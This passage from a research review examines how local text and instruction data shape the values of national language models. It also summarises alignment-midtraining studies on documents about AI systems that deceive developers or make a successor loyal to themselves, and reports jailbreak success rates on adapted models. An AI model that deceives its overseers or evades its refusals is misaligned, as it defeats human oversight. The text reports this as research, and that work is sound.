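They also found that an average over a whole corpus can hide a strong lean on one subject. In CulturaX, a large public collection of web text, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was up to 24 per cent. A builder who collects text in a language where the state controls much of the press could therefore teach a model the government's view of itself, even if most of the corpus were harmless. This concern goes well beyond China, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media in training corpora across 114 languages.

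### Text about how AI systems behave

The midtraining experiments with the most carefully measured amounts of data concern how AI systems behave, such as whether a model would deceive its developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They added synthetic documents to one model's data, making up about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well. They gave another model the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and had no user or assistant turns.

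Each test question gave the model a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Without the added documents, the base model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The documents about good behaviour reduced this to 9 per cent, while those about bad behaviour raised it only to 51 per cent. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the documents about good behaviour reduced the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, and those about bad behaviour had no effect.

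All the models then went through the same two passes over 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, followed by preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs. A large difference remained after this post-training. When a system prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on the good documents chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model without them.

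The timing of the good examples mattered less than one might expect. In a comparison of training schedules, the rate after post-training was 13.2 per cent when 5.5 billion tokens of good examples were spread throughout base training, and 15.2 per cent when just 500 million were added at the very end, mixed equally with ordinary text. This is encouraging for builders who start from someone else's base model, because they can only add examples at the end.

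After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI systems chose bad actions less often than the model with no added documents. This result doesn't fit a simple account in which models become like the characters they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a kind of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If something similar holds for national values, text about a local dispute could make a model more responsive to later training on the subject, whichever side the text favoured.

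OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of document on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. The training used 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens), either all good or all bad, followed by supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In most ordinary chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents had similar results, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. All three had about the same average results in tests where the model acted as an agent.

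So an effect that looks large on questions resembling the training documents may be almost absent elsewhere. Nie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments with value ratings, where large changes on a questionnaire came with modest changes in judgements about real conflicts.

### The same value as documents and as answers

A proper comparison of the two routes would train one base model on the same value content as raw text and, separately, as instruction data, with equal numbers of training tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) come closest in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, where they tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more considerate of animals. They used two datasets of about 2,500 examples each. One contained invented institutional reports and policy papers that present animal welfare as part of good decision-making, and the other contained questions about animals with compassionate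 answers.

The test had 26 open questions, and a judge model scored each answer on up to 13 points, such as whether it acknowledged evidence that an animal can feel pain. The researchers then trained both versions on ordinary instruction examples, mostly unrelated to animals, and tested them again:

| Further ordinary instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
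|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document version trained on 27 times as many tokens as the other version, which may be why the documents seem far more effective. It trained on 5.12 million tokens about animal welfare, while the other version's answers averaged 74 tokens each and totaled only 0.19 million. The experiment also started from the chat version of Llama, not the base model, so it can't show how either kind of data would shape a model's first assistant character.

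Later training on unrelated examples raised the score of the question-and-answer version by 11 points, although it taught the model nothing obvious about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the structure of the data caused the rise. If so, structure might also explain some of the fall in the other column. The judge gives higher scores to answers that discuss trade-offs, uncertainty and downstream effects, and a model that has learned to answer briefly has less room for these.

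The judge is another reason for caution. The researchers tried documents written by three models, and those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the highest scores, 46.7 per cent against 37.3 and 38.4. The same model served as the judge, so it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. In a better-controlled comparison, a version trained on documents about animals scored 55.7 per cent, and one trained on similar documents about urban density scored 44.8. The content made a real difference of about 11 points, much less than the 36-point gap between documents and answers.

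Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tested whether the documents need to mention AI. They trained the base version of Llama on 5,400 documents that either praised concern for animal welfare in general or stated that AI assistants naturally develop it. The documents about AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate. Marks and colleagues' persona selection account predicts this result, since only those documents describe an AI assistant.

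### A few contrary examples

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason for scepticism. Its experiments use a fictional world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, or choose the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, the base models had no existing tendency to favour or reject the charter, although they had already learned about saving money.

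The main model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. It trained first on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then on 100 million tokens of general instruction data, and finally on 8,192 examples of the task. In every task example, following the charter and minimising cost led to the same crew, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive was right. In tests where the two motives led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A version trained instead on documents about clerks who minimise cost chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

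Midtraining had determined how the model would interpret ambiguous examples. But replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with cases where the clerk chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter prescribed cut the charter model's rate from 90 to 13 per cent. In the opposite test, the cost-minimising model's rate fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

The paper gives the size of the contrary data as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. The charter documents were more than 2,000 times larger than either figure. The answers made up only about 2 per cent of each example, so fewer than 2,000 tokens stated the contrary choice.

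More midtraining didn't solve the problem. Across three models and up to a billion tokens of midtraining, changing the mix of final examples had more effect than changing the number of tokens. Both motives became weaker even when contrary examples were matched by an equal number that supported the charter.

The models' descriptions of themselves barely changed. After the contrary examples, the charter model recalled the charter as well as before, and its replies in conversation still expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often. Anyone testing it with a questionnaire would have concluded that its values were intact. Whether a national model's survey answers shift is therefore weak evidence about the advice it will give.

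Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining carries over to rules that the final training examples leave out. Those examples always followed the charter but never involved two of its seven clauses. On cases that depended on those two clauses, midtraining on charter documents raised GLM's score from 19 to 53 per cent and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, so text about a rule apparently helps much more if it shows someone applying it.

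The effect of midtraining also depended on the final training method. Charter midtraining gave another Gemma model an advantage of 34 percentage points over a control when the final training used supervised examples, but only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from single training runs in one simple setting, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the pattern.

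### Why the studies disagree

Set side by side, the studies show that the amount of text about a value can't by itself predict whether the effect lasts:

| Study | Text about the value | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout base training | 5.5 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens of conversations, then 270,000 preference pairs | Bad choices at 9% instead of 34% |
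| Tice and colleagues, at the end | 500 million | The same | Nearly as much as with the full dose |
| OpenAI | 340 million | Supervised training and reinforcement learning on reasoning | A small difference on similar questions, none on average in agent tests |
| Baines and colleagues, ambiguous examples | 190 million | 100 million tokens of instructions, then 8,192 examples | 90% follow the charter |
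| Baines and colleagues, 2% contrary | 190 million | The same, with 164 examples replaced | 13% follow the charter |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5 million | 5,000 short instruction examples | No clear advantage over question-and-answer data |

Token counts alone don't explain how well these effects lasted. The effect lasted well in the late version of Tice and colleagues' experiment, where a literal reading of elasticity predicts the smallest effect because the later conversation data was eight times larger than the document data. In the animal study, the documents' advantage disappeared even though they probably contained far more tokens than the later answers.

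A better explanation is that the effect of later data depends on whether it bears on the same choices. Tice and colleagues' post-training included safety examples, but most were about users asking for dangerous or toxic material. Few concerned an AI system itself deceiving people or seeking power, so they provided little evidence against what the model had learned earlier. In the trading experiment, the ambiguous examples were neutral between the two motives. Only the 164 contrary examples distinguished between them, and those bore on exactly the choice the test measured. Under the Bayesian account of persona selection, neutral examples don't change the odds, but a few highly distinctive ones can reverse them. The fast reversal is therefore less surprising than the ratio of tokens makes it seem.

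This explanation doesn't cover the animal study, where the effect faded even though the later examples were mostly irrelevant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from a base model. Order can't fully explain it, since ordinary instruction tuning also greatly reduced compassion in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own experiment with the base version of Llama. It may also matter that they used a dose a hundred times smaller than Tice and colleagues' late dose, trained only a small set of extra parameters, and used an open-ended test, which is more sensitive to changes in how a model writes than a choice between two options.

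OpenAI's experiments differ from those of Tice and colleagues mainly in what they tested. On questions close to the training documents, both found effects in the same direction. The differences between OpenAI's models fade in realistic conversations and agent tasks, which Tice and colleagues' smaller models couldn't have handled.

### From AI behaviour to national values

Instruction data relevant to a value can easily override a much larger amount of earlier text, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. For national models, the later data is rarely neutral. EstLLM's builders followed their Estonian text with about 626,000 instruction pairs, all in English. If 2.6 per cent of these leaned politically, as in Olmo 3's instruction data, there would be about 16,000 political pairs. The contrary examples that reversed the charter model made up the same proportion of its data, but the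 political pairs would be spread over many issues, and some would agree with Estonian opinion. The builder can't assume that general instructions will preserve the local text's influence.

The results of the successful experiments are harder to apply to an ordinary national corpus. Their documents addressed the value directly, often in thousands of variations on one scenario, and many described the AI assistant itself. Tice and colleagues wrote an average of about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour for each of 2,671 test questions. A national corpus covers a subject such as the care of elderly parents far less densely, and it mostly describes people rather than AI assistants.

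Training on national values also has to overcome more earlier training than the charter did. The charter was new to the models, while a foreign base model has already been trained on plenty of text about marriage, religion and authority, with a foreign balance of opinion. On the other hand, most such models have seen at least some text about the country in question, so the new documents wouldn't have to create a local character from nothing.

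A builder could try to combine the two approaches by writing midtraining documents, with worked cases, about an assistant that gives advice as a thoughtful Estonian or Vietnamese person would. None of the midtraining experiments did this. Their results suggest that such documents would shift the model's value defaults more per token than a newspaper archive would, provided that the later instruction data includes matching examples.

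### What more local text buys in cultural knowledge

Continued pretraining has a clearer effect on what a model knows about a country. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, compared Japanese adaptations of foreign models with models whose developers had included a large amount of Japanese from the start. They estimated the computing cost of each model's Japanese training as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of Japanese tokens, and compared it with scores on three tests of cultural understanding. The relationship was roughly

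score = a + b · log(parameters × Japanese tokens)

where a and b are constants. For a model of fixed size, going from 10 to 20 billion Japanese tokens should therefore add as many points as going from 50 to 100 billion. There is no threshold in this curve, only steadily rising costs for the same gain.

One adaptation, Swallow, made large gains. On a quiz of general questions about Japan, it scored 58.3 per cent, compared with 30.7 for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model from which it was built. On a second quiz, it scored 65.5 against 27.5. But bakeneko, an adaptation of Qwen 2.5 32B, did worse than its base on two of the three tests. Sarashina 2.2, a model of only 3 billion parameters with a large share of Japanese in its original training, came close to Swallow on the first quiz, at 52.0 per cent, and beat it on the second, at 68.2.

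Takase and Honda conclude that continued pretraining is no more efficient than training from scratch for cultural understanding, because each unit of Japanese compute yields about the same improvement either way. Continued pretraining still saves a builder the compute needed for general ability, which depended on total training regardless of language. The fit is loose, with Japanese compute explaining 57 per cent of the variation in cultural scores. The models also come from different developers with different recipes, and the researchers had to estimate how much Japanese each one was trained on from the languages it produced when generating text freely.

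These tests measure knowledge, though, and a model can get a perfect score on them without any change in its value defaults. If persona selection is right, the extra knowledge should still help indirectly, by reducing the number of instruction examples needed to bring out a Japanese character. The two routes would then be complementary, but the cultural scores can't confirm this.

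## What released national models show

Released national models are full-scale tests of the two routes, made with the corpora and instruction sets that builders use in practice. Their developers usually publish how much local data they used but test only language and knowledge. Zhang, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) describe the Danish model SnakModel in *Lessons Learned from Training an Open Danish Large Language Model*, and Ng, Nguyen and colleagues describe two models for Southeast Asia in *SEA-LION*. Outside researchers have done more of the testing on values. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested Indian models, including Nanda and Sarvam-M, in *Fluent but Foreign*, and AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tested the Arabic model AceGPT in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*.

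| National model | Foreign starting model | Continued pretraining | Instruction examples | Value measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnakModel | Llama 2 7B | 13.6 billion words | 3.7 million | None by its developers |
| SEA-LION v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Gemma 2 9B | 200 billion tokens, 55% in Southeast Asian languages | 16.8 million | None by its developers |
| EstLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 billion tokens, 24% Estonian | 766,000 | None by its developers |
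| Nanda | Llama 3 | – | – | Opinion surveys |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral 3.1 24B | – | – | Opinion surveys |
| AceGPT-Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | – | – | Opinion surveys, with personas |

The last three rows have no doses because neither group of researchers related its results to the amount of training data. In the first three rows, builders tend to combine the two routes, and both doses are large. SnakModel's 12,500 updates, each on 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, come to about 26 billion tokens. Its 3.7 million instruction pairs are hundreds of times more than the few thousand examples used in the route that needs less data.

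Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) describes a Latin American model that starts from Llama 3 and draws on more than 8 terabytes of text from over 30 institutions. At roughly four bytes per token, that would be about 2 trillion tokens, ten times as many as SEA-LION used. But cleaning usually shrinks such a corpus a lot. SnakModel's fell from 24.6 billion words to 13.6 billion after its developers removed duplicates and text in other languages.

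### What each route added to SnakModel

SnakModel's developers also trained Llama 2 on the Danish instructions without the Danish text. This separates the two routes on two tests with Danish content, one on the meaning of proverbs and one made up of official citizenship tests:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Proverbs | Citizenship tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original base model | 38.7% | 57.1% |
| With Danish instructions only | 49.1% | 58.5% |
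| With Danish text only | 69.1% | 60.9% |
| With both | 71.1% | 71.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement on proverbs came from the raw text. On the citizenship tests, the two kinds of training added 1.4 and 3.9 points separately, but nearly 15 together. A plausible reason is that a model can train on text about Danish history without learning to answer questions about it. On another test, the version trained only on raw text tended to continue a question rather than answer it.

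Performance on both tests levelled off after 2,000 to 5,000 updates, or about 4 to 10 billion tokens. An early version of Munin started from a different base model, Mistral 7B, and trained on less text, about 1 billion words of Danish. It scored 83.0 per cent on proverbs, compared with 64.5 per cent for Mistral.

Instruction data alone, without continued pretraining, changed one default, the language of the answer. The original Llama 2 models often failed to write Danish even when a prompt told them to. After training on the translated instructions, they answered in Danish even when the prompt was in English. But the language of an answer is much easier to specify than a view on divorce, and 3.7 million pairs is a lot of data.

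### Six Indian models on the cultural map

Agarwal and colleagues compared six Indian models with six global ones. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim 2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, which have between 7 and 24 billion parameters. The global models were GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Aya. Four of the Indian models were built on models in the global group. All twelve were instruction-tuned versions.

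The researchers first placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They asked each model the map's ten questions 100 times each, using ten wordings of a system prompt that asked it to answer as an average human being and told it not to abstain. No model landed in India's part of the map, where values are both traditional and survival-oriented, under any prompt. Aryabhatta was similar to India on the first axis but closer to Western societies on the second, and Gajendra was the other way round.

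With the default prompt, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States is. Sarvam-M was the closest of the six, but Mistral 3.1, the model it was built from, was even closer.

When the prompt asked for the answers of an average person in India, the global models moved about 20 per cent closer to India, while the Indian models moved only 6 per cent closer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training may have made the Indian models more rigid. Translating the questions into Hindi moved the Indian models 18 per cent closer to India, but mainly because it also moved them towards the United States.

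### Scoring a tilt between two countries

Ten questions are a thin basis for a verdict, so Agarwal and colleagues also used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indian and American opinion differed. For each question, they computed the probability that a model gives to each answer, averaged over up to 24 orderings of the options. They then compared that distribution with the share of people in each country who had chosen each answer:

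Sim(P, Q) = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no answer in common. The cultural alignment differential (CAD) is the difference between two similarities:

CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

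A negative value means that the model is closer to American opinion. Because the Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, the model's distances from the two countries can't differ by more than the distance between the countries themselves. Dividing by that distance gives a normalised differential, which runs from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian):

nCAD = CAD / (1 − Sim(India, US))

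One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country:

| Answer | India | United States | Sarvam-M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

From these rounded figures, Sarvam-M's similarity is about 0.232 to India and 0.589 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.478. This gives:

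- CAD = 0.232 − 0.589 = −0.357
- nCAD = −0.357 / (1 − 0.478) = −0.68

On this question, Sarvam-M leaned 68 per cent of the way towards American opinion, compared with an average of 22 per cent over all 94 questions. Krutrim and Nanda also leaned significantly towards the United States, while the other three Indian models were close to neutral. No model, Indian or global, leaned significantly towards India.

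Telling the Indian models whose views to give, or prompting them in Hindi, changed the normalised score by only 0.02 to 0.06 on average.

The score also depends on how certain a model is. On the question about military rule, a model that always gave India's most common answer, "very good", would have an nCAD of 0.45. A model that chose among the five answers at random would do better, at 0.61, because Indian opinion on this question is more evenly spread than American opinion. A chat model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer is therefore at a disadvantage, whatever its values, while a weak model whose answers are close to random may look more Indian than it is. Airavata and Gajendra, two of the neutral models, performed close to chance on questions about etiquette, so their neutral scores may be partly due to near-random answers.

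### Did Indian training make the tilt worse?

Sarvam-M's tilt was slightly larger than that of Mistral 3.1, which sounds as if Indian training had made the model more American. The similarities behind the score tell a different story. These are the averages with the default prompt for each Indian model whose starting model was also in the study:

| Model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | CAD |
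|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | −0.10 → −0.11 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | −0.04 → −0.01 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | −0.04 → 0.00 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | −0.11 → 0.02 |

All four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than their foreign counterparts, and three of them also leaned less towards the United States. The fourth, Sarvam-M, moved closer to Indian and American opinion by nearly the same amount, so its lean hardly changed. These results suggest that local training had some effect on the opinions the models express.

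Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an American respondent is a closer proxy for Indian values than any of the Indian models, which is true on the cultural map but not on the Pew questions. On those questions, American opinion had an average similarity to Indian opinion of 0.48, while the Indian models Nanda, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra all scored between 0.54 and 0.61.

Adaptation may simply have made the models less certain, which would bring their answers closer to opinion in both countries. The table is consistent with this, since similarity to American opinion also rose in every pair. The averages don't show whether the models became less confident or moved toward Indian views.

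### Knowledge of customs and everyday suggestions

Agarwal and colleagues also tested what the models knew about customs, with 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States:

| Starting model → Indian model | Accuracy on India | Accuracy on the United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
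| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta scored higher on knowledge of India than its starting model. The small changes deserve little weight, because two percentage points is about one question out of 46. The researchers report even these as statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times, which doesn't make the sample of questions larger.

The sharpest loss was in judging etiquette. When the prompt named India but didn't explain the relevant custom, Mistral 3.1 was right 61 per cent of the time and Sarvam-M 35 per cent, close to chance on three-option questions. In one scenario, a guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, while Sarvam-M consistently accepted it.

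Sarvam-M was also less accurate than Mistral when the prompt stated the rule, scoring 64 per cent against 78 on Indian scenarios and 77 per cent against 88 on American ones. The model needed no knowledge of India when it was given the rule, so part of the decline was probably in its ability to apply a stated rule.

The last experiment came closest to ordinary use. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 people in India to write short essays, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. Its non-Indian suggestions included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, as well as a barbecue for an essay about Indian Independence Day.

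When the researchers told the model it was assisting an Indian user, all of its first suggestions were Indian. It could evidently suggest plenty of Indian foods and famous people but didn't do so by default. Persona selection would predict this if local training had supplied or preserved the knowledge without making an Indian character the default. The model's descriptions were still generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with its help were only slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing (0.575, or 0.578 with the prompt about an Indian user) than essays written with GPT-4o (0.559).

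### Is scarce local text to blame?

Agarwal and colleagues attribute these results to a shortage of culturally grounded data, especially in pretraining. They argue that Western users write most of the web text in pretraining corpora, and that a small amount of local data can't offset it. They also found that the instruction data for almost every Indian model was either tiny or translated from English. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra used machine translations with limited native Hindi material, such as 6,000 how-to articles.

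The published amounts of local training data support part of this argument. SEA-LION's 200 billion tokens include about 110 billion in ten Southeast Asian languages, equal to 0.7 per cent of the 15.6 trillion tokens in Llama 3's main pretraining run. EstLLM's Estonian text is equal to less than 0.1 per cent of that run. If a model's values depended on each country's share of all its training text, developers of national models could do little to change them.

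But they evidently depend on more than that share. In the controlled experiments, a thousand partisan answers greatly changed GPT-3.5's answers, and a few thousand documents of state media were enough to change Llama 2's answers about the Chinese government. Mistral 3.1 answered 81 per cent of the questions about Indian customs correctly before anyone adapted it, so a lack of Indian text can't explain why Sarvam-M suggested sushi.

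Agarwal and colleagues note that Krutrim leaned strongly towards American opinion, even though an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch. The company may have trained it on much the same English web text as other models, which would fit their explanation. If so, "foreign base" is the wrong name for the problem, since a domestic developer can reproduce it.

The translated instruction data seems a more likely cause, since more of it would only strengthen any foreign slant in the original answers. SnakModel's 3.7 million instruction pairs came almost entirely from machine translation, and the native Danish part of the largest source had fewer than 100 examples. SnakModel's developers used translations because nothing better existed, a common problem for smaller languages.

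Testing either explanation would require models that differ in little besides the amount or content of their local data, but the Indian models differ in almost everything.

### Arabic adaptation and Egyptian answers

AceGPT is the strongest evidence that local training can bring a model closer to local opinion. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 13B Chat. They describe AceGPT as a version of that model fine-tuned on Arabic and English data. They matched 303 Egyptian respondents to the World Values Survey with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Each prompt described one of these people, including their home region, and asked one of 30 survey questions.

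The researchers put each question in four wordings and took the majority answer from five samples for each wording. They left out cases where the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, since those can't distinguish the two countries. One score was the percentage of exact matches. The other gave partial credit on ordered scales:

score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

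These are the results for the two models:

| Survey and prompt language | Exact matches, Llama 2 → AceGPT | With partial credit, Llama 2 → AceGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Egypt, Arabic prompts | 23.3 → 30.6 | 44.7 → 49.5 |
| Egypt, English prompts | 25.6 → 28.8 | 48.0 → 46.2 |
| United States, English prompts | 37.4 → 29.9 | 63.9 → 54.6 |
| United States, Arabic prompts | 36.0 → 25.5 | 62.3 → 51.1 |

With Arabic prompts, agreement with Egyptians rose on both scores. With English prompts, exact matches increased but the partial-credit score fell, so the answers that didn't match were further off. Agreement with Americans fell in every comparison, and these drops were larger than the gains in agreement with Egyptians.

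AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that every model they tested was closer to the American respondents than to the Egyptian ones. For AceGPT, this depends on the score used. Averaged over both prompt languages, its answers exactly matched the Egyptians' 29.7 per cent of the time and the Americans' 27.7 per cent. Llama 2's figures were 24.5 and 36.7 per cent, so by this measure adaptation reversed the order of the two countries.

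However, every prompt described a person, so these results measure the values a model can express on request. AceGPT got better at answering as Egyptians and worse at answering as Americans. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the decline to the model forgetting some of its knowledge of American culture as it adapted to Arabic data. A new Egyptian default might also have influenced its answers as Americans. Asking the same 30 questions with no persona would help distinguish these explanations.

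AceGPT and Sarvam-M both came closer to local opinion than the models they started from, but agreement with Americans fell for AceGPT and rose for Sarvam-M. AceGPT's developers had aimed for cultural alignment as well as fluency, and AlKhamissi and colleagues credit this localised training for the model's leading results on an Arabic test of culture and values. The changes in agreement with Americans may differ because of the content of the training, or because the two models were tested in very different ways.

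### Sovereign models in six languages

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, tested ten models on 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Two of the models, Typhoon from a Thai company and Nordic-Llama3 from AI Sweden, were adaptations of Llama 3 8B, which was also in the study.

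Neither adapted model beat Llama 3 on the questions for its own country. Typhoon answered 45.8 per cent of the Thai questions correctly, against 47.1 per cent for Llama 3. On the Norwegian questions, Nordic-Llama3 scored 61.4 per cent and Llama 3 scored 62.4 per cent. These gaps are only a few questions wide. There was no Swedish test, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to a Swedish developer.

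Nordic-Llama3 had larger losses elsewhere, falling from 97 to 83 per cent in English and from 47 to 22 in Thai, which suggests that the adaptation had damaged the model generally. Typhoon's scores in other languages mostly stayed within a few points of Llama 3's.

Native speakers also rated the models' answers to questions about local life on a five-point scale. In Thai, Llama 3 received 1.0 for fluency and 3.5 for socio-cultural alignment, while Typhoon received 3.0 for both. Typhoon was more fluent but no better attuned to Thai norms. Only 15 people did the rating for all six languages, so the half-point difference in alignment means very little, but the gain in fluency is large.

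These tests cover knowledge and manners more than values. The safety test is more relevant to defaults, because refusing harmful requests is a stance the foreign developer trained into the model. Chae and colleagues combined ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks succeeded 15.6 per cent of the time on Llama 3 and about two to three times as often on Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3.

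Adaptation had therefore weakened one of the foreign model's defaults without any sign that the builders intended it. Weakening a default is easier than installing a new one, so a national model can lose some of its American caution without gaining a particularly Thai or Nordic default in its place.

### National models on Chinese bases

A growing number of builders start from Chinese models. Bakeneko, for example, is a Japanese adaptation of Qwen 2.5. Most evidence about what models built on them inherit concerns political censorship, a much narrower subject than family, religion or work. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, Qwen avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests.

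This kind of default can pass to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, avoided politically sensitive questions in several languages, and that models trained on its outputs did the same. A builder could therefore import Chinese political defaults into an American base model by using a Chinese model to write the instruction data.

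Builders can also train such defaults away, at least in part. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided. The fine-tuned models refused less often and kept their reasoning ability. Other researchers reached a similar result by removing the parameters most associated with censorship. Both methods targeted this behaviour directly, whereas general training on Japanese or Thai text might not change it.

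The best test of whether broader values change would be to ask a Qwen model the same questions before and after a national adaptation. Qwen's defaults might start closer to local values than an American base model's would. For example, a Chinese model may already give advice about ageing parents that many people in Singapore or Japan would accept, in which case a small change after local training would not mean that the training had failed.

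Human answers for such a test now exist. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who answered over 6,000 questions about concrete situations. People's answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in those situations. Yao and colleagues also found that people with different priorities can give similar answers, so agreement between a Chinese model and Japanese users on one question may not extend to another.

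### Comparing a model with its foreign parent

Comparing a national model with its foreign parent is seldom a true before-and-after test. Indian builders often started from a base model, which can't answer a survey reliably, so Agarwal and colleagues used the foreign developer's own chat version for comparison. Airavata and Llama 2's chat version, for example, share the same pretraining, but Airavata was then trained on instruction data from its Indian builders, while the chat version was trained on Meta's. A difference between them could therefore come from the Indian builders' training or from Meta's.

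The Llama version of SEA-LION started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a foreign model already trained to act as an assistant. The developers added 200 billion tokens of text, then about 9.5 million instruction pairs, mostly in English and about reasoning, mathematics and code. A second set of 7.3 million pairs included 5 million in Southeast Asian languages, generated by Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Any stances in those Southeast Asian-language answers would be American or Chinese in origin.

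The developers then merged the parameters of several models to recover abilities that training had eroded. One of these was the original Llama 3.1 Instruct, which they also used as the base for the final merge. The finished model averaged 61.8 on a set of Southeast Asian language tests, up from 41.5 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. But merging in the foreign assistant could also restore some of its values, and testing the finished model wouldn't show which step they came from.

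The samples are also small. Only four of the six Indian models were tested in the same study as their starting model, and two of those four started from Llama 2. The models differ in age, size and general ability, all of which affect how well they follow a questionnaire. With so few models, even complete training data records wouldn't be enough to plot reliably how values change with the amount of local training data.

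SnakModel could help avoid some of these problems because its developers released versions saved throughout the Danish pretraining. They had already given the same instruction tuning to versions from different points in that training to compare language skills. Asking such a series value questions, with reversed scales and no persona, would show how a model's defaults change as the amount of local text grows while everything else stays the same.

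## Tests of whether the old values remain

A builder with both the foreign model and the adapted one can test whether training selected a local character or rewrote the original values. In either case, the adapted model would give local answers to the questions in its training data, so the useful tests use questions unlike those or train the model further.

| Test | If training selected a character | If it rewrote the values | What else could explain a good result |
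|---|---|---|---|
| Ask with no country named, in several languages | Local answers, perhaps only in the local language | Local answers everywhere | The model has one set of opinions for all languages |
| Ask for choices unlike the training examples | Local, where the character has a view | Local | The test resembles the training data after all |
| Train on unrelated material, then ask again | Local, unless the material suggests someone else | Local | Nothing in the material bore on the question |
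| Train towards the old default and towards a new one | The old one returns sooner | Neither has an advantage | The model can no longer play any character well |

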